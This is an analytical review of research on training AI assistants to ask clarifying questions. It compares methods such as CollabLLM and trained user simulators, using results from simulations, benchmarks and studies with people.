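Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that their training method, CIGAsk, transfers across datasets. Mostly this means that the method works when they train a new model on each dataset, including Abg-CoQA. It doesn't show that a trained model can handle unfamiliar requests.

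One of their experiments does test this. They trained a model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts, with a simulated user who knew the intended meaning. The reward for each question was the change it made to a fixed model's confidence in the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

The model also gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and lost 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. After training, it asked about 87.3% of PACIFIC's ambiguous questions and 26.0% of its clear ones.

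Li and colleagues then gave this model 500 questions from NQ Open, the collection of Google searches that AmbigQA is based on. It asked for clarification on 9.4% of them. They interpret this as a conservative policy that avoids needless questions. But if 56% of these searches were ambiguous, as AmbigQA's annotators found, the model asked about at most 17% of the ambiguous ones. It was also far less likely to ask about a search than about a clear question on company accounts, which suggests that its tendency to ask depended partly on the subject.

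Some of the model's questions were sensible, such as which episode of a television series the user meant. But when a user searched for who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", the model asked which year. A person would probably find that irritating, and an assistant that knows the date doesn't need to ask.

The assistant asked for clarification less often when it was trained with a less reliable simulator, because good questions no longer improved its results. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a small model that gave an answer consistent with its own goal in only one of the eight cases they checked. The assistant trained with the small model asked for clarification on 46.2% of PACIFIC's ambiguous questions, compared with 87.3% for the one trained with GPT-4o.

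### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Training on code may make a model ask more about a passage on Meryl Streep because the model could already detect some ambiguity and training made it more willing to act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) provides evidence that models can already detect ambiguity. It tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they were simply given the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

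Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat a passage as a sign that the question has an answer. Many assistants search for documents before replying, so they may ask less often in use than in a test without documents.

The models were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But the pattern agrees with a more recent finding by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in which models asked about fewer than 11% of incomplete queries.

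If models already have this ability, a little training could have a broad effect, which would help explain why CollabLLM's behaviour changed outside coding after training on only a few hundred problems. It would also help explain the needless questions. Most of Su and Cardie's models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, because they classified too many questions as ambiguous. Training such a model to ask for clarification whenever it classifies a question as ambiguous will produce many needless questions. This explanation is a conjecture, since Su and Cardie did not train any models.

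Training on clear requests that look ambiguous may reduce the problem. He and colleagues included many such examples when they trained small models to ask questions in document search. In one, a user who has mentioned working in the Northeast division asks when the services of "this division" are available. When they removed these examples from the training data, accuracy on such requests fell from 87.3% to 35.4%, while the share of ambiguous requests that the model caught rose from 84.6% to 97.1%. The ambiguity in their test questions was deliberate, so this is evidence about how to train a selective model, not about natural vagueness.

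### Asking at the right time and asking the right thing

In their Abg-CoQA test, Wu and colleagues gave CollabLLM credit for any clarifying question about an ambiguous request, so "Could you tell me more?" would count as much as asking whether "she" meant the actress or her character. Nobody answered the questions or checked whether the model's final answers improved. Their separate study with people is better evidence of usefulness.

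In CLAIM's evaluation, a judging model also checked whether each question concerned the right missing information. On CLAMBER, CLAIM's questions did in 63.71% of cases, compared with 32.98% for the better of the untrained 8B models. People who compared replies side by side preferred CLAIM's to those of most other models, although ties were more common against larger ones. But these people were assessing questions about someone else's request, so their preferences don't show whether the person who made the request could have answered.

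*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking often and asking well. Two doctoral students made its 419 programming tasks incomplete by deleting one to three pieces of information from each, so the tasks are not naturally vague. The students also recorded a key question for each gap. A model earns 1 / log2(i + 1) when its i-th question is a key question, so earlier ones count for more, and a repeated or irrelevant question earns nothing. The score is the model's total divided by the highest total possible with the number of questions it asked or the number of gaps, whichever is smaller.

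On a task with two gaps, a model that asks one irrelevant question and then one key question scores 0.63 / 1.63 = 0.39. A model scores 1 if it asks one key question and stops, even though the other gap remains. Fang and colleagues therefore use a second measure for whether a model asks the right number of questions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the most questions, 2.22 per task, which was about half a question more than the tasks required. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54. Their scores for asking key questions were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.30. Gemini's success rate was 14.0 percentage points lower than on complete instructions, and DeepSeek's was 10.9 points lower, so Gemini's extra questions did not lead to better programs.

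Human annotation doesn't guarantee that a gap is real, either. One task concerns a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes a card. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty when a card has to be removed, but that follows from the two numbers, which are still in the text. The model's program failed because it started with no cards, contrary to the instructions. In another task, the students deleted an example of a shortest palindrome, but the remaining text still specifies the shortest one. Fang and colleagues attribute both failures to not asking a question, although more careful reading would have been enough to avoid them.

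These collections also consist mainly of short questions and programming exercises, whereas WildBench draws on requests that people made to chatbots for their own purposes. A model can do well on the short questions and exercises by noticing an unclear pronoun or a missing year, but someone who wants help with a difficult letter may leave out something much harder to identify.

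## Studies with people in which the training helped

In a study with people, the person who makes a request also answers the assistant's questions, and researchers can check whether the answers improve the result. M R and colleagues tested an assistant that helps describe pictures with people, and Wu and colleagues did the same with CollabLLM as a writing assistant. Both assistants learned from simulated users, and both did better with people than the models they started from.

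### Recovering deleted details of a picture

M R and colleagues began with long, human-written descriptions of photographs. A model removed eight details from the description of a photograph of a road sign. The resulting request still mentioned a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole and two birds on a light pole, but not the black horse and buggy on the sign, the blue sky or a tree.

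A program hid between 1 and 15 details from each description, choosing the number at random so that the assistant couldn't learn to rely on a fixed number of questions. The program was more likely to hide details that a model had rated as important. For example, the model rated the horse and buggy 0.9 out of 1 and the tree 0.5.

The assistant was Qwen3 8B, the same small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used for CLARITI. In training, it asked one question for each hidden detail and then wrote a complete description, which a judging model checked for the hidden details. It attempted each request 32 times, and the credit for an attempt depended on how it compared with the others:

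credit = share recovered in this attempt − average share recovered in all 32 attempts

If one attempt recovers six of the sign's eight details and the average attempt recovers four, its credit is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely. Subtracting the average matters because some details are easy to guess. Most attempts might include a blue sky even without asking about it, which would raise the average along with the individual scores, while few would include a horse and buggy unless a question had brought it up.

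The simulated user had the complete description but had to answer only what the assistant asked, reveal one detail at a time, and refuse open-ended questions. If the description didn't cover a point, the simulated user had to say it had no preference. These rules guard against the catch-all questions that the cooperative simulator encouraged in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*.

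M R and colleagues had a judging model audit 667 of the simulator's answers to the trained assistant. The assistant had asked about all but 1% of the hidden details that the simulator revealed. But 31% of the answers contained two or more hidden details, and for 81% of the details revealed, the question had named only a topic, such as the background. The assistant therefore had some incentive to ask fairly broad questions, though not completely open ones.

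The researchers trained one version with a patient user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient user, who could stop at any point. The table shows the average share of hidden details that each version recovered on 78 new descriptions. The base model's figures are approximate, calculated from the published differences between the models.

| Test condition | Base model | Trained with a patient user | Trained with an impatient user |
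|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Assistant decides how much to ask, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

With a patient user, asking questions raised the base model's recovery by about 13 points and the patient-trained model's by 65 points. Training made little difference when the models could not ask, so the trained model had not simply become better at guessing. It may also have become better at using the answers, because the training credit applied to the final description as well as to the questions.

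When the assistants could decide how much to ask, the base model rarely asked anything and recovered about as little as when it was not allowed to ask. The trained versions asked questions but often stopped too soon. They recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to ask one question for each hidden detail.

Training with an impatient user gave no clear advantage, even when the test user was also impatient. M R and colleagues had thought it might teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. Since it didn't seem to help, they used only the version trained with a patient user in their tests with people.

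### Asking people about a photograph

The researchers preregistered their plan for the human study. Their analysis covered 76 people, who each tried to recreate six photographs with an image generator. Each person used the trained assistant for three photographs and the base model for the other three, in random order. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph and wrote a prompt. The assistant then asked questions one at a time until the participant stopped it or had answered 15. It combined the prompt and the answers into a description, and the generator made a single image from that description.

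The participants decided for themselves what to mention in these prompts, which had a median length of 74 words. They left things out even though the photograph was in front of them, and nobody deleted anything from what they wrote. Both the requests and the answers therefore differed from those in training. The researchers could also compare the results with a definite target, the photograph.

There was no list of hidden details to score, so M R and colleagues measured similarity instead. They used a model that turns each text or image into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. The gain in each round was:

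gain = similarity(final result, target) − similarity(initial result, target)

For text, the initial result is the participant's prompt, the final result is the assistant's description, and the target is the original description of the photograph. For images, the initial and final results are the pictures generated from the prompt and from the assistant's description, and the target is the photograph.

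| Average per round | Base model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in text similarity | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Duration | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The gains were about twice as large with the trained assistant, although people answered fewer of its questions. Text similarity rose by an average of about 0.012 per answer with the trained assistant and 0.004 with the base model.

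It is hard to say how much a gain of this size matters to a user. The trained assistant's advantage in image similarity was 0.0075, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they could see the difference. They offered a bonus for close matches but paid it to everyone.

Another comparison also shows that these scores are imperfect. M R and colleagues compared the texts directly with the photograph and found that the assistant's final description was less similar to it than the participant's prompt had been. Similarity fell by about 0.020 with the base model and 0.010 with the trained assistant. They suspect that this measure is sensitive to how long and specific a text is. The trained assistant did better on every comparison they made, but here that means only that similarity fell less than with the base model.

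The benefit of training was also much smaller with people than in simulation:

| Trained assistant compared with base model | In simulation | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in text similarity | 0.157 | 0.017 |
| Advantage in image similarity | 0.050 | 0.0075 |
| Length of each question | 22 to 37 words longer | 21 words longer |
| Length of each answer | 7 to 10 words longer | 17 words longer |
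| Questions answered | More, if the assistant decided how much to ask | Fewer |

The advantages in simulation come from tests with a patient user and one question per hidden detail. With people, the advantage was roughly a ninth as large for text and a seventh as large for images. This doesn't mean that most of the skill failed to carry over, because the simulated user answered eight or nine questions on average, about three times as many as people did with the trained assistant. People's own prompts may also have left out less detail.

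When M R and colleagues adjusted for the number of answers and the choice of photograph, the trained assistant's advantage with people rose to 0.034 in text and 0.014 in images. In rounds with four answers, they estimated a text advantage of 0.057. They found no clear advantage in rounds with one answer or none, which supports the idea that the benefit came from the conversation.

These adjusted figures may be biased because participants chose when to stop. Someone who answers four of the trained assistant's longer questions may be more persistent than someone who answers four of the base model's. The unadjusted averages avoid this problem because every participant used both assistants in random order. The advantage is smaller in those averages but still statistically significant for both text and images.

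### When people stopped answering

In simulation, when the assistant could decide how much to ask, training increased the number of questions answered because the base model rarely asked. In the human study, both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them or they reached the limit, so the drop from 4.90 answers to 2.81 reflects when participants chose to stop.

M R and colleagues suggest that the rounds were shorter because people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. But people may also have stopped because they found the trained assistant's questions tiring, since these were longer and led to longer answers. The researchers did not ask people how demanding the questions were, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

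People saved time by answering fewer questions. Each additional answer took about 46 seconds. When people gave the same number of answers, the two assistants took almost the same time, although the margin of error was about a minute either way.

People stopped much earlier than the impatient simulator would have. The simulator's stopping point followed this rule:

P(the user answers b questions or fewer) = (b / B)^1.5

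Here B is the maximum number of questions. With a maximum of 15, as in the human study, such a user would answer nine or ten questions on average, while people answered 3.9 across the two assistants. When a user stays for two thirds of the questions, an assistant has only a weak incentive to ask the best ones first. This may be one reason why training with the impatient simulator had so little effect.

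The program also chose in advance when the simulated user would stop, so neither a tedious question nor a very useful one could end the conversation sooner. M R and colleagues propose making the user's patience depend on how much important information is left to communicate. That would be an improvement, but a realistic simulated user should probably also lose patience with bad questions.

### Why the questions suited people

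The trained assistant also asked different kinds of questions. M R and colleagues used a language model to summarize how the conversations differed. The base model asked more yes-or-no questions and more about single properties, such as the colour of lanterns or whether a statue was Roman or Greek. The trained assistant more often asked what the background, the foreground or some other part of the picture should include. People gave the trained assistant longer answers and hedged less. The summary lists themes with selected examples, so it doesn't show exactly how common each kind of question was.

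Some of the hedging with the base model came from people who could see the picture but did not know the answer. A person can describe a building's windows and roof without knowing the name of its style. One participant replied, "I think maybe gothic revival".

Training probably reduced such questions because of how the simulated user answered. If the original description didn't name an architectural style, the simulated user said it had no preference, so the assistant got no information by asking. The assistant did better by asking about things that people mention when they describe a photograph. The study's participants were looking at photographs of the same kind, so they could usually answer those questions too.

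Training and use match well here, but they would not in many other tasks. Someone who wants a picture for a party invitation may have no particular background in mind. Asking them what the background should include gives them another decision to make, and they may have turned to the assistant so that it would make such decisions. M R and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be unsure of their preferences or change them along the way. Their participants had a fixed target and could look at it whenever they liked.

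The study also could not test whether the assistant would ask nothing when a request was complete. It always asked at least one question, and a prompt for copying a photograph nearly always leaves something out. The simulations where the assistant could decide how much to ask did not include complete requests either.

The evidence with people comes from one small model and one kind of task. It compares the trained model with the same model before training, so it does not show whether the training works better than other ways of getting a model to ask good questions, such as giving it more careful instructions.

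M R and colleagues also departed from their registered plan by excluding only sessions shorter than 25 minutes, rather than 30, a change that they say affected three participants. This small change seems unlikely to explain a difference that appeared in every similarity measure.

### Writing with CollabLLM

Participants in Wu and colleagues' study had more freedom to decide what they wanted. The researchers recruited 201 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person chose a topic from a list and made notes in response to at least six questions about it. Someone writing a futuristic detective story, for example, might note who the detective was and what crime needed solving.

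They then worked with one of three assistants without knowing which one it was:

- Llama 3.1 8B, the base model
- the same base model with instructions to ask clarifying questions and make suggestions
- CollabLLM, trained from the same base model

The conversation had to last at least eight exchanges. Participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, then rated the finished document and the conversation as a whole. They received $10 each.

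Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%, compared with the base model. In the study, 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document as very good (9 or 10), compared with 39.3% of the base model's users, a difference of 17.6 percentage points. If the reported satisfaction increase comes from this difference, it does not mean that the average rating rose by 17.6%.

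The average ratings were much closer. In their summary for Microsoft Research, Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM beat the better of the other two assistants by 0.12 points on document quality and 0.14 on the interaction. The shares of people who rated their document at least good were also close, at 91.4% for CollabLLM and 88.5% for the base model.

The groups were also fairly small. The published percentages are consistent with 58 people using CollabLLM and 61 using the base model. If those numbers are right, 33 people in the first group and 24 in the second rated their document as very good. The margin of error on the gap between the two percentages would be almost 18 points, about as large as the gap, so the difference could be due to chance. The result for engagement is somewhat clearer, since 63.8% of CollabLLM's users found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% of the base model's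 users.

The base model's ratings during the conversation fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while those of the other two assistants rose. CollabLLM's ratings were consistently higher than those of the assistant instructed to ask questions. This suggests that people didn't tire of CollabLLM over a conversation of moderate length, although they had agreed to stay for at least eight exchanges.

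### Better questions or better collaboration

These results are about CollabLLM as a whole, and its training rewarded more than good questions. People may have preferred it because its replies were easier to read, its suggestions were useful or it organized the work well. One participant praised it for helping them focus on one part of the story at a time, which doesn't necessarily require a clarifying question.

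Wu and colleagues do not report how many questions each assistant asked people, or how often an answer changed the document. In M R and colleagues' simulations, the tests without questions helped separate asking from guessing. A version of CollabLLM trained the same way but not allowed to ask questions would have done the same in Wu and colleagues' study.

People spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the base model instructed to ask questions, and 10.4% less than with the base model without those instructions. These figures imply that the instructions made the base model about 6% slower to work with. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". Asking more questions was therefore not enough to save people time, so CollabLLM's training must have changed something else, perhaps including how well it chose its questions.

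CollabLLM had a milder form of the same problem. One of its users complained about having to repeat information they had already given.

The training did little to discourage such questions. The length penalty was small in the coding tasks and only a fifth as large in the writing tasks. The simulated user was instructed to provide details when the assistant asked for them, and had no instruction to object to a repeated question.

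Other comments suggest that some of CollabLLM's questions were useful. One participant said the questions made them think of things they had "never thought of". Another, whom Wu and colleagues quote on the project's website, expected a quick summary but received questions first, and felt that the result needed less editing to make it personal. The researchers selected these comments, so the quotes don't show how common such experiences were.

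The first comment also describes a benefit that training on deleted details doesn't reward. A deleted detail exists before the assistant asks about it, and CollabLLM's simulated user worked towards an existing article. A real writer may form a preference only because the assistant asked, and the document may be better for it. If the assistant helped people discover what they wanted, that is encouraging for vaguer requests, but the study didn't measure it separately.

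The study's instructions also made people vaguer and more patient than they otherwise might have been, and so more like the simulated user. Wu and colleagues told the simulated user to start with vague or incomplete demands. They asked participants to share their notes gradually and to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions.

The eight required exchanges also made questions less of a burden. In ordinary use, someone might want a draft after one message, and each question delays it. A participant who has to complete eight exchanges anyway loses much less by using two or three of them for questions. Questions still take time to read and answer, and CollabLLM did reduce the total time participants spent, but they could not show impatience by leaving early, as people could in M R and colleagues' study.

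Suh and colleagues followed Wu and colleagues' procedure with 283 people but got a less favourable result. The assistant they had trained with a role-played simulator did about as well as the version without that training.

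## A controlled study in which role-played training did not carry over

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one small assistant, each with a different user simulator but otherwise in the same way. Any differences between the assistants should therefore come from the simulators or from random variation between training runs.

### Four simulated users

All four simulators in the main comparison used the same model, Qwen2.5 14B:

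- The instructions-only simulator was a general model told to act as a user. It wrote every message, including the first.
- The real-openings simulator had the same instructions, but each conversation began with a message that somebody had sent to ChatGPT, taken from WildChat.
- The persona simulator also started from real messages. It then played a randomly chosen character, such as an impatient user, a careless typist or someone who asks for things the assistant can't do.
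- The fine-tuned simulator started from real messages too, but had further training on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

The first simulator used Wu and colleagues' instructions to start with vague demands, which should have given the assistant many chances to ask questions. But the impatient persona worked against this, because it was told to answer clarifying questions as briefly as possible or deflect them with "just guess".

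When Suh and colleagues replayed real conversations, the fine-tuned simulator also usually stopped where the person had stopped, while the role-played simulators almost never ended a conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced this kind of fine-tuned simulator, describes the same behavior in role-played simulators. It attributes their cooperative, well-structured messages to the training that makes a model a good assistant.

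### The hidden goal and the score

The simulated user pursued a goal that was summarised from a real WildChat conversation and hidden from the assistant. Conversations were limited to five exchanges, and 91% of WildChat conversations fit within that limit.

The two judging models were instructed to assess whether the assistant had addressed what the user wanted, provided useful information and expressed it clearly. The reward was the average of their scores.

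The assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, attempted each request five times. The persona simulator played the same character in all five attempts, so no attempt lost credit merely because its user was more difficult. A full training run used about 100,000 conversations.

The judges' instructions don't mention questions. Asking could raise the score only if it led to better replies within the five exchanges, and the short summaries often left little for a question to uncover. For example, if the summary includes only the user's wish for a more concise text and the assistant asks who will read it, the simulator has to invent an answer. The judges may reward the assistant for following that answer, but they wouldn't penalize an assistant that never asked, because the preference doesn't exist until the simulator invents it. In training on deleted details, an assistant usually scores lower if it fails to ask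 about a missing detail.

### How a predictable user limits training

In this kind of training, an assistant learns only from the conversations it gets into, which depend partly on how the user reacts:

P(next user message | conversation so far, assistant's reply)

Suh and colleagues argue that a role-played simulator puts nearly all of this probability on a few similar messages. For example, if the assistant drafts a personal statement with headings and bullet points, a role-played user might thank it and ask for more detail about leadership in nearly every attempt. The assistant would get a lot of practice at adding detail to a structured draft, but little at handling a person who writes "no, shorter", pastes in an old version without explanation or misreads the draft. When a real user does one of these things, the assistant is in a situation it has never been scored on, and each weak reply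 can take the conversation further from the ones it practiced.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it, because the fine-tuned simulator was not only more varied than the role-played ones but also differed in tone, message length and when it stopped. The persona simulator was an attempt to add variety through instructions, and it made little difference to the trained assistant.

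### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave them the same kinds of writing task as in the CollabLLM study, again with a choice of topics and some preparatory questions. This time, each person wrote with two anonymous assistants for at least five exchanges. Both assistants replied to every message, and their replies appeared side by side. The participant picked one and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

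The study compared three assistants: the untrained one, the one trained with the instructions-only simulator and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people judged each pair. The researchers counted a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / all choices

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions-only training against no training | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
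| Fine-tuned-simulator training against no training | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator training against instructions-only training | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training the assistant with the instructions-only simulator made no detectable difference to which replies people preferred. Training it with the fine-tuned simulator made people more likely to prefer its replies, although they still chose the untrained assistant's reply about two times in five.

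The last row of the table reflects two changes, because the fine-tuned simulator also began with real messages and the instructions-only one did not. The participants never used an assistant trained with real opening messages and role-played follow-ups, so their choices can't show how much each change contributed.

### The same assistants on WildBench

An automatic test, WildBench, separates the effects of the two changes. It contains 1,024 conversations from WildChat that were not used in training. The assistant receives a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three judging models, different from those used in training, check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. One assistant beats another on a conversation if its reply meets more of the requirements.

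| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Instructions only | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Real openings and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Real opening messages helped, but the fine-tuned simulator's later messages seem to have mattered more. When both assistants' training conversations began with real messages, the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the real-openings simulator 60.0% of the time. Training with personas added to the real openings beat training with real openings alone only 51.0% of the time, which could be chance.

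The fine-tuned simulator had its largest advantage over the instructions-only one in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the checklists, followed by role-playing and editing. The two showed no clear difference in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in these two subjects depends mainly on solving the problem, while open-ended work depends on following what the user wants as the conversation develops.

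WildBench may favor the fine-tuned simulator, because the simulator learned from WildChat users and the test conversations also come from WildChat. That could be one reason its assistant beat the untrained assistant by more on WildBench than in the study with people.

### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues repeated the persona training with two newer, more capable models, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B, playing the user. The resulting assistants beat the untrained one 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, respectively, compared with 61.3% for the assistant trained with the original persona simulator. The differences among these rates are too small to distinguish from chance.

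Larger versions of the fine-tuned simulator did produce better assistants, but nearly all of the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Assistants trained with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, respectively. The larger versions were also better at predicting what real users had written. Even the smallest version produced an assistant at least as good as the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-played simulator.

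According to *Flipping the Dialogue*, better assistants make worse simulated users. That fits the lack of improvement here, as well as Zhou and colleagues' finding that more capable models did not reliably resemble human customers. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no stable ranking by size either. They trained tool-using agents, some with a smaller model simulating the customer and some with a larger one. After four passes through the training data, each kind of agent did better with the simulator it had trained with. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

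### Swapping the simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulator, including a second fine-tuned one trained on later conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT. The scores are the judges' averages, converted to a 0–100 scale. Each row is a simulator used in the test, and each column is an assistant, named after the simulator it trained with.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Instructions only | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
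|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the instructions-only simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. Not all of this 15.6-point drop is a failure to transfer, because the fine-tuned simulator is harder to work with. The untrained assistant's score also dropped, from 68.5 to 60.9.

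Comparing scores within a row is fairer. When tested with the instructions-only simulator, the untrained assistant scored 68.5 and the one trained with that simulator scored 88.5, a gain of 20.0 points. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the same two assistants scored 60.9 and 72.9, a gain of 12.0 points, or 60% of the gain with the first simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained similar amounts in both rows, 20.2 and 21.6 points.

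By this measure, role-played training carried over in part, which makes the result with people more puzzling. The assistant gained 12 points with a fairly realistic simulated user but showed no detectable gain with real ones. The fine-tuned simulator may still be easier to satisfy than a person. The same two judges scored both the training and this test, so the assistant may also have learned what they score highly. On WildBench, which other models judged, its advantage over the untrained assistant was small.

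The assistant trained with real openings and role-played follow-ups fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on, but the gap stayed about the same with its own simulator. One would expect this if unfamiliar reactions lead an assistant steadily further from what it practised.

### Did any of the assistants ask better questions?

Suh and colleagues do not report, in the main text or appendices, how many clarifying questions any assistant asked. They measured whether people and judges preferred the replies. An assistant could improve on both measures by writing better drafts without asking any questions.

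WildBench provides even less evidence about questions. The conversation is fixed and the assistant writes only one reply, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the test cannot reward a question that improves a later answer. A reply that only asks a good question would probably fail most of the checklist.

In an extra experiment, the researchers trained another assistant without any simulator, by giving it real WildChat conversations and scoring its next reply. This method gives an assistant no credit for what a question makes possible later. Yet the assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements, almost the same as the 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and it won 49.3% of their direct comparisons. The gains on WildBench therefore don't require any skill at asking. In longer conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored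 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100, but the researchers did not test the assistant trained without a simulator on real people.

The study with people involved real conversations, but its design lets both assistants benefit from a question that only one of them asks. For example, one assistant might ask who will read a personal statement while the other writes a draft. If the participant picks the question and answers it, both assistants receive the answer before writing their next replies. Both drafts can improve, so the improvement doesn't favour either assistant. The one that asked gets credit only if the participant preferred its question to a finished draft when the two appeared side by side.

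This could hide any useful questions that either trained assistant asked. The 50.6% result is good evidence that people did not prefer the replies of the assistant trained with the instructions-only simulator, but weak evidence about whether any questions it asked would have helped someone using it alone.

Participants' comments suggest they were mostly judging drafts. Suh and colleagues reproduce six selected comments, which are about length, structure, headings, ideas and tone. One person found the fine-tuned simulator's assistant "more personal and natural", while another liked the instructions-only one because it produced a longer letter. None of the six comments mentions a question. The researchers have released the trained assistants and the simulated conversations, so somebody could count the questions without repeating the training.

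The choice of participants and assistants also limits how far the result generalizes. Participants picked their topics from a list and had made notes, so they probably had clearer wishes than someone who comes to an assistant with only a vague idea of what they want. The assistant had 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A stronger one might already handle terse or confusing users, and so gain less from a realistic simulator.

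Each assistant in the study with people also came from a single training run, so the confidence intervals account for differences between participants but not between training runs with the same simulator. In one of Bao and colleagues' tests, three runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 percentage points in the share of tasks completed.

But luck is unlikely to explain the order on WildBench. Suh and colleagues repeated the training with an even smaller assistant, and its four versions finished in the same order, beating the model from before training 54.9%, 57.9%, 60.2% and 67.0% of the time. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also found that simulators trained on WildChat produced better assistants than role-played simulators did.

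### How far the result conflicts with CollabLLM's

CollabLLM also trained with a role-played simulator, and people liked it better than its base model. The two studies reported their results differently, but a rough conversion is possible using the shares of people who rated CollabLLM's and the base model's documents highly.

The ratings fall into three bands: very good, good and lower. If we picked one CollabLLM user and one base-model user at random, the CollabLLM user's rating would be in the higher band 38.5% of the time and in the same band 40.3% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win, CollabLLM's win rate would be 58.7%.

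That looks much better than 50.6%. But with only about 60 people in each group, the margin of error is nine or ten points either way, so the gap between the studies could be due to chance. Rating a document by itself is also different from choosing between two replies. If the disagreement is real, several differences could be responsible:

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues' instructions-only training |
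|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| Simulated user | GPT-4o mini; for writing, it had a finished article as its goal | Qwen2.5 14B; it had a short summary of its goal |
| Reward | Match with the article, a length penalty and a rating for interactivity | A general rating for helpfulness |
| How people judged | Used one assistant throughout and gave scores from 1 to 10 | Chose between two replies at every exchange |
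| Compared with | The base model, with and without instructions to ask | The base model, and an assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator |

The information the simulators were given may matter more than how they were made. Their construction probably isn't the main explanation, since both were general models playing a part with very similar instructions. CollabLLM's simulated writer had a whole article to draw on, so a question that brought out the article's tone or main argument could raise the score directly. In the other study, the simulator often had no specific information to give.

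A related difference is that CollabLLM's reward included credit for relevant questions, while Suh and colleagues' helpfulness score gave them no separate credit. Suh and colleagues adapted that score from a baseline used by Wu and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues applied the baseline to one reply at a time, it produced worse documents and less interaction than their forward-looking reward. Suh and colleagues applied their version to whole conversations, which should help.

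The reward cannot fully explain the result either, because training with the same helpfulness score and a fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant that people preferred. Perhaps a general reward works only with a realistic simulated user, while a reward tied to specific content can make up for a less realistic one. Neither study tested how these two factors combine.

The way people judged the assistants could also explain the disagreement, even if the assistants were equally skilled. When someone used CollabLLM, only CollabLLM could use the answers to its questions. People also rated the finished document, which those answers could have improved. If Wu and colleagues had shown two replies side by side, people might have preferred drafts to CollabLLM's questions.

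The choice of comparison assistant affects how large the benefit looks. CollabLLM scored only slightly higher on document quality than the better of its two comparison assistants. Suh and colleagues did not test an untrained assistant instructed to ask questions, so their study can't show whether training with either simulator was better than adding a few sentences of instructions. The base models may also matter. The larger Llama model might have been better able to use what it learned, but nobody has trained both models in the same way.

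### Experiments that would settle it

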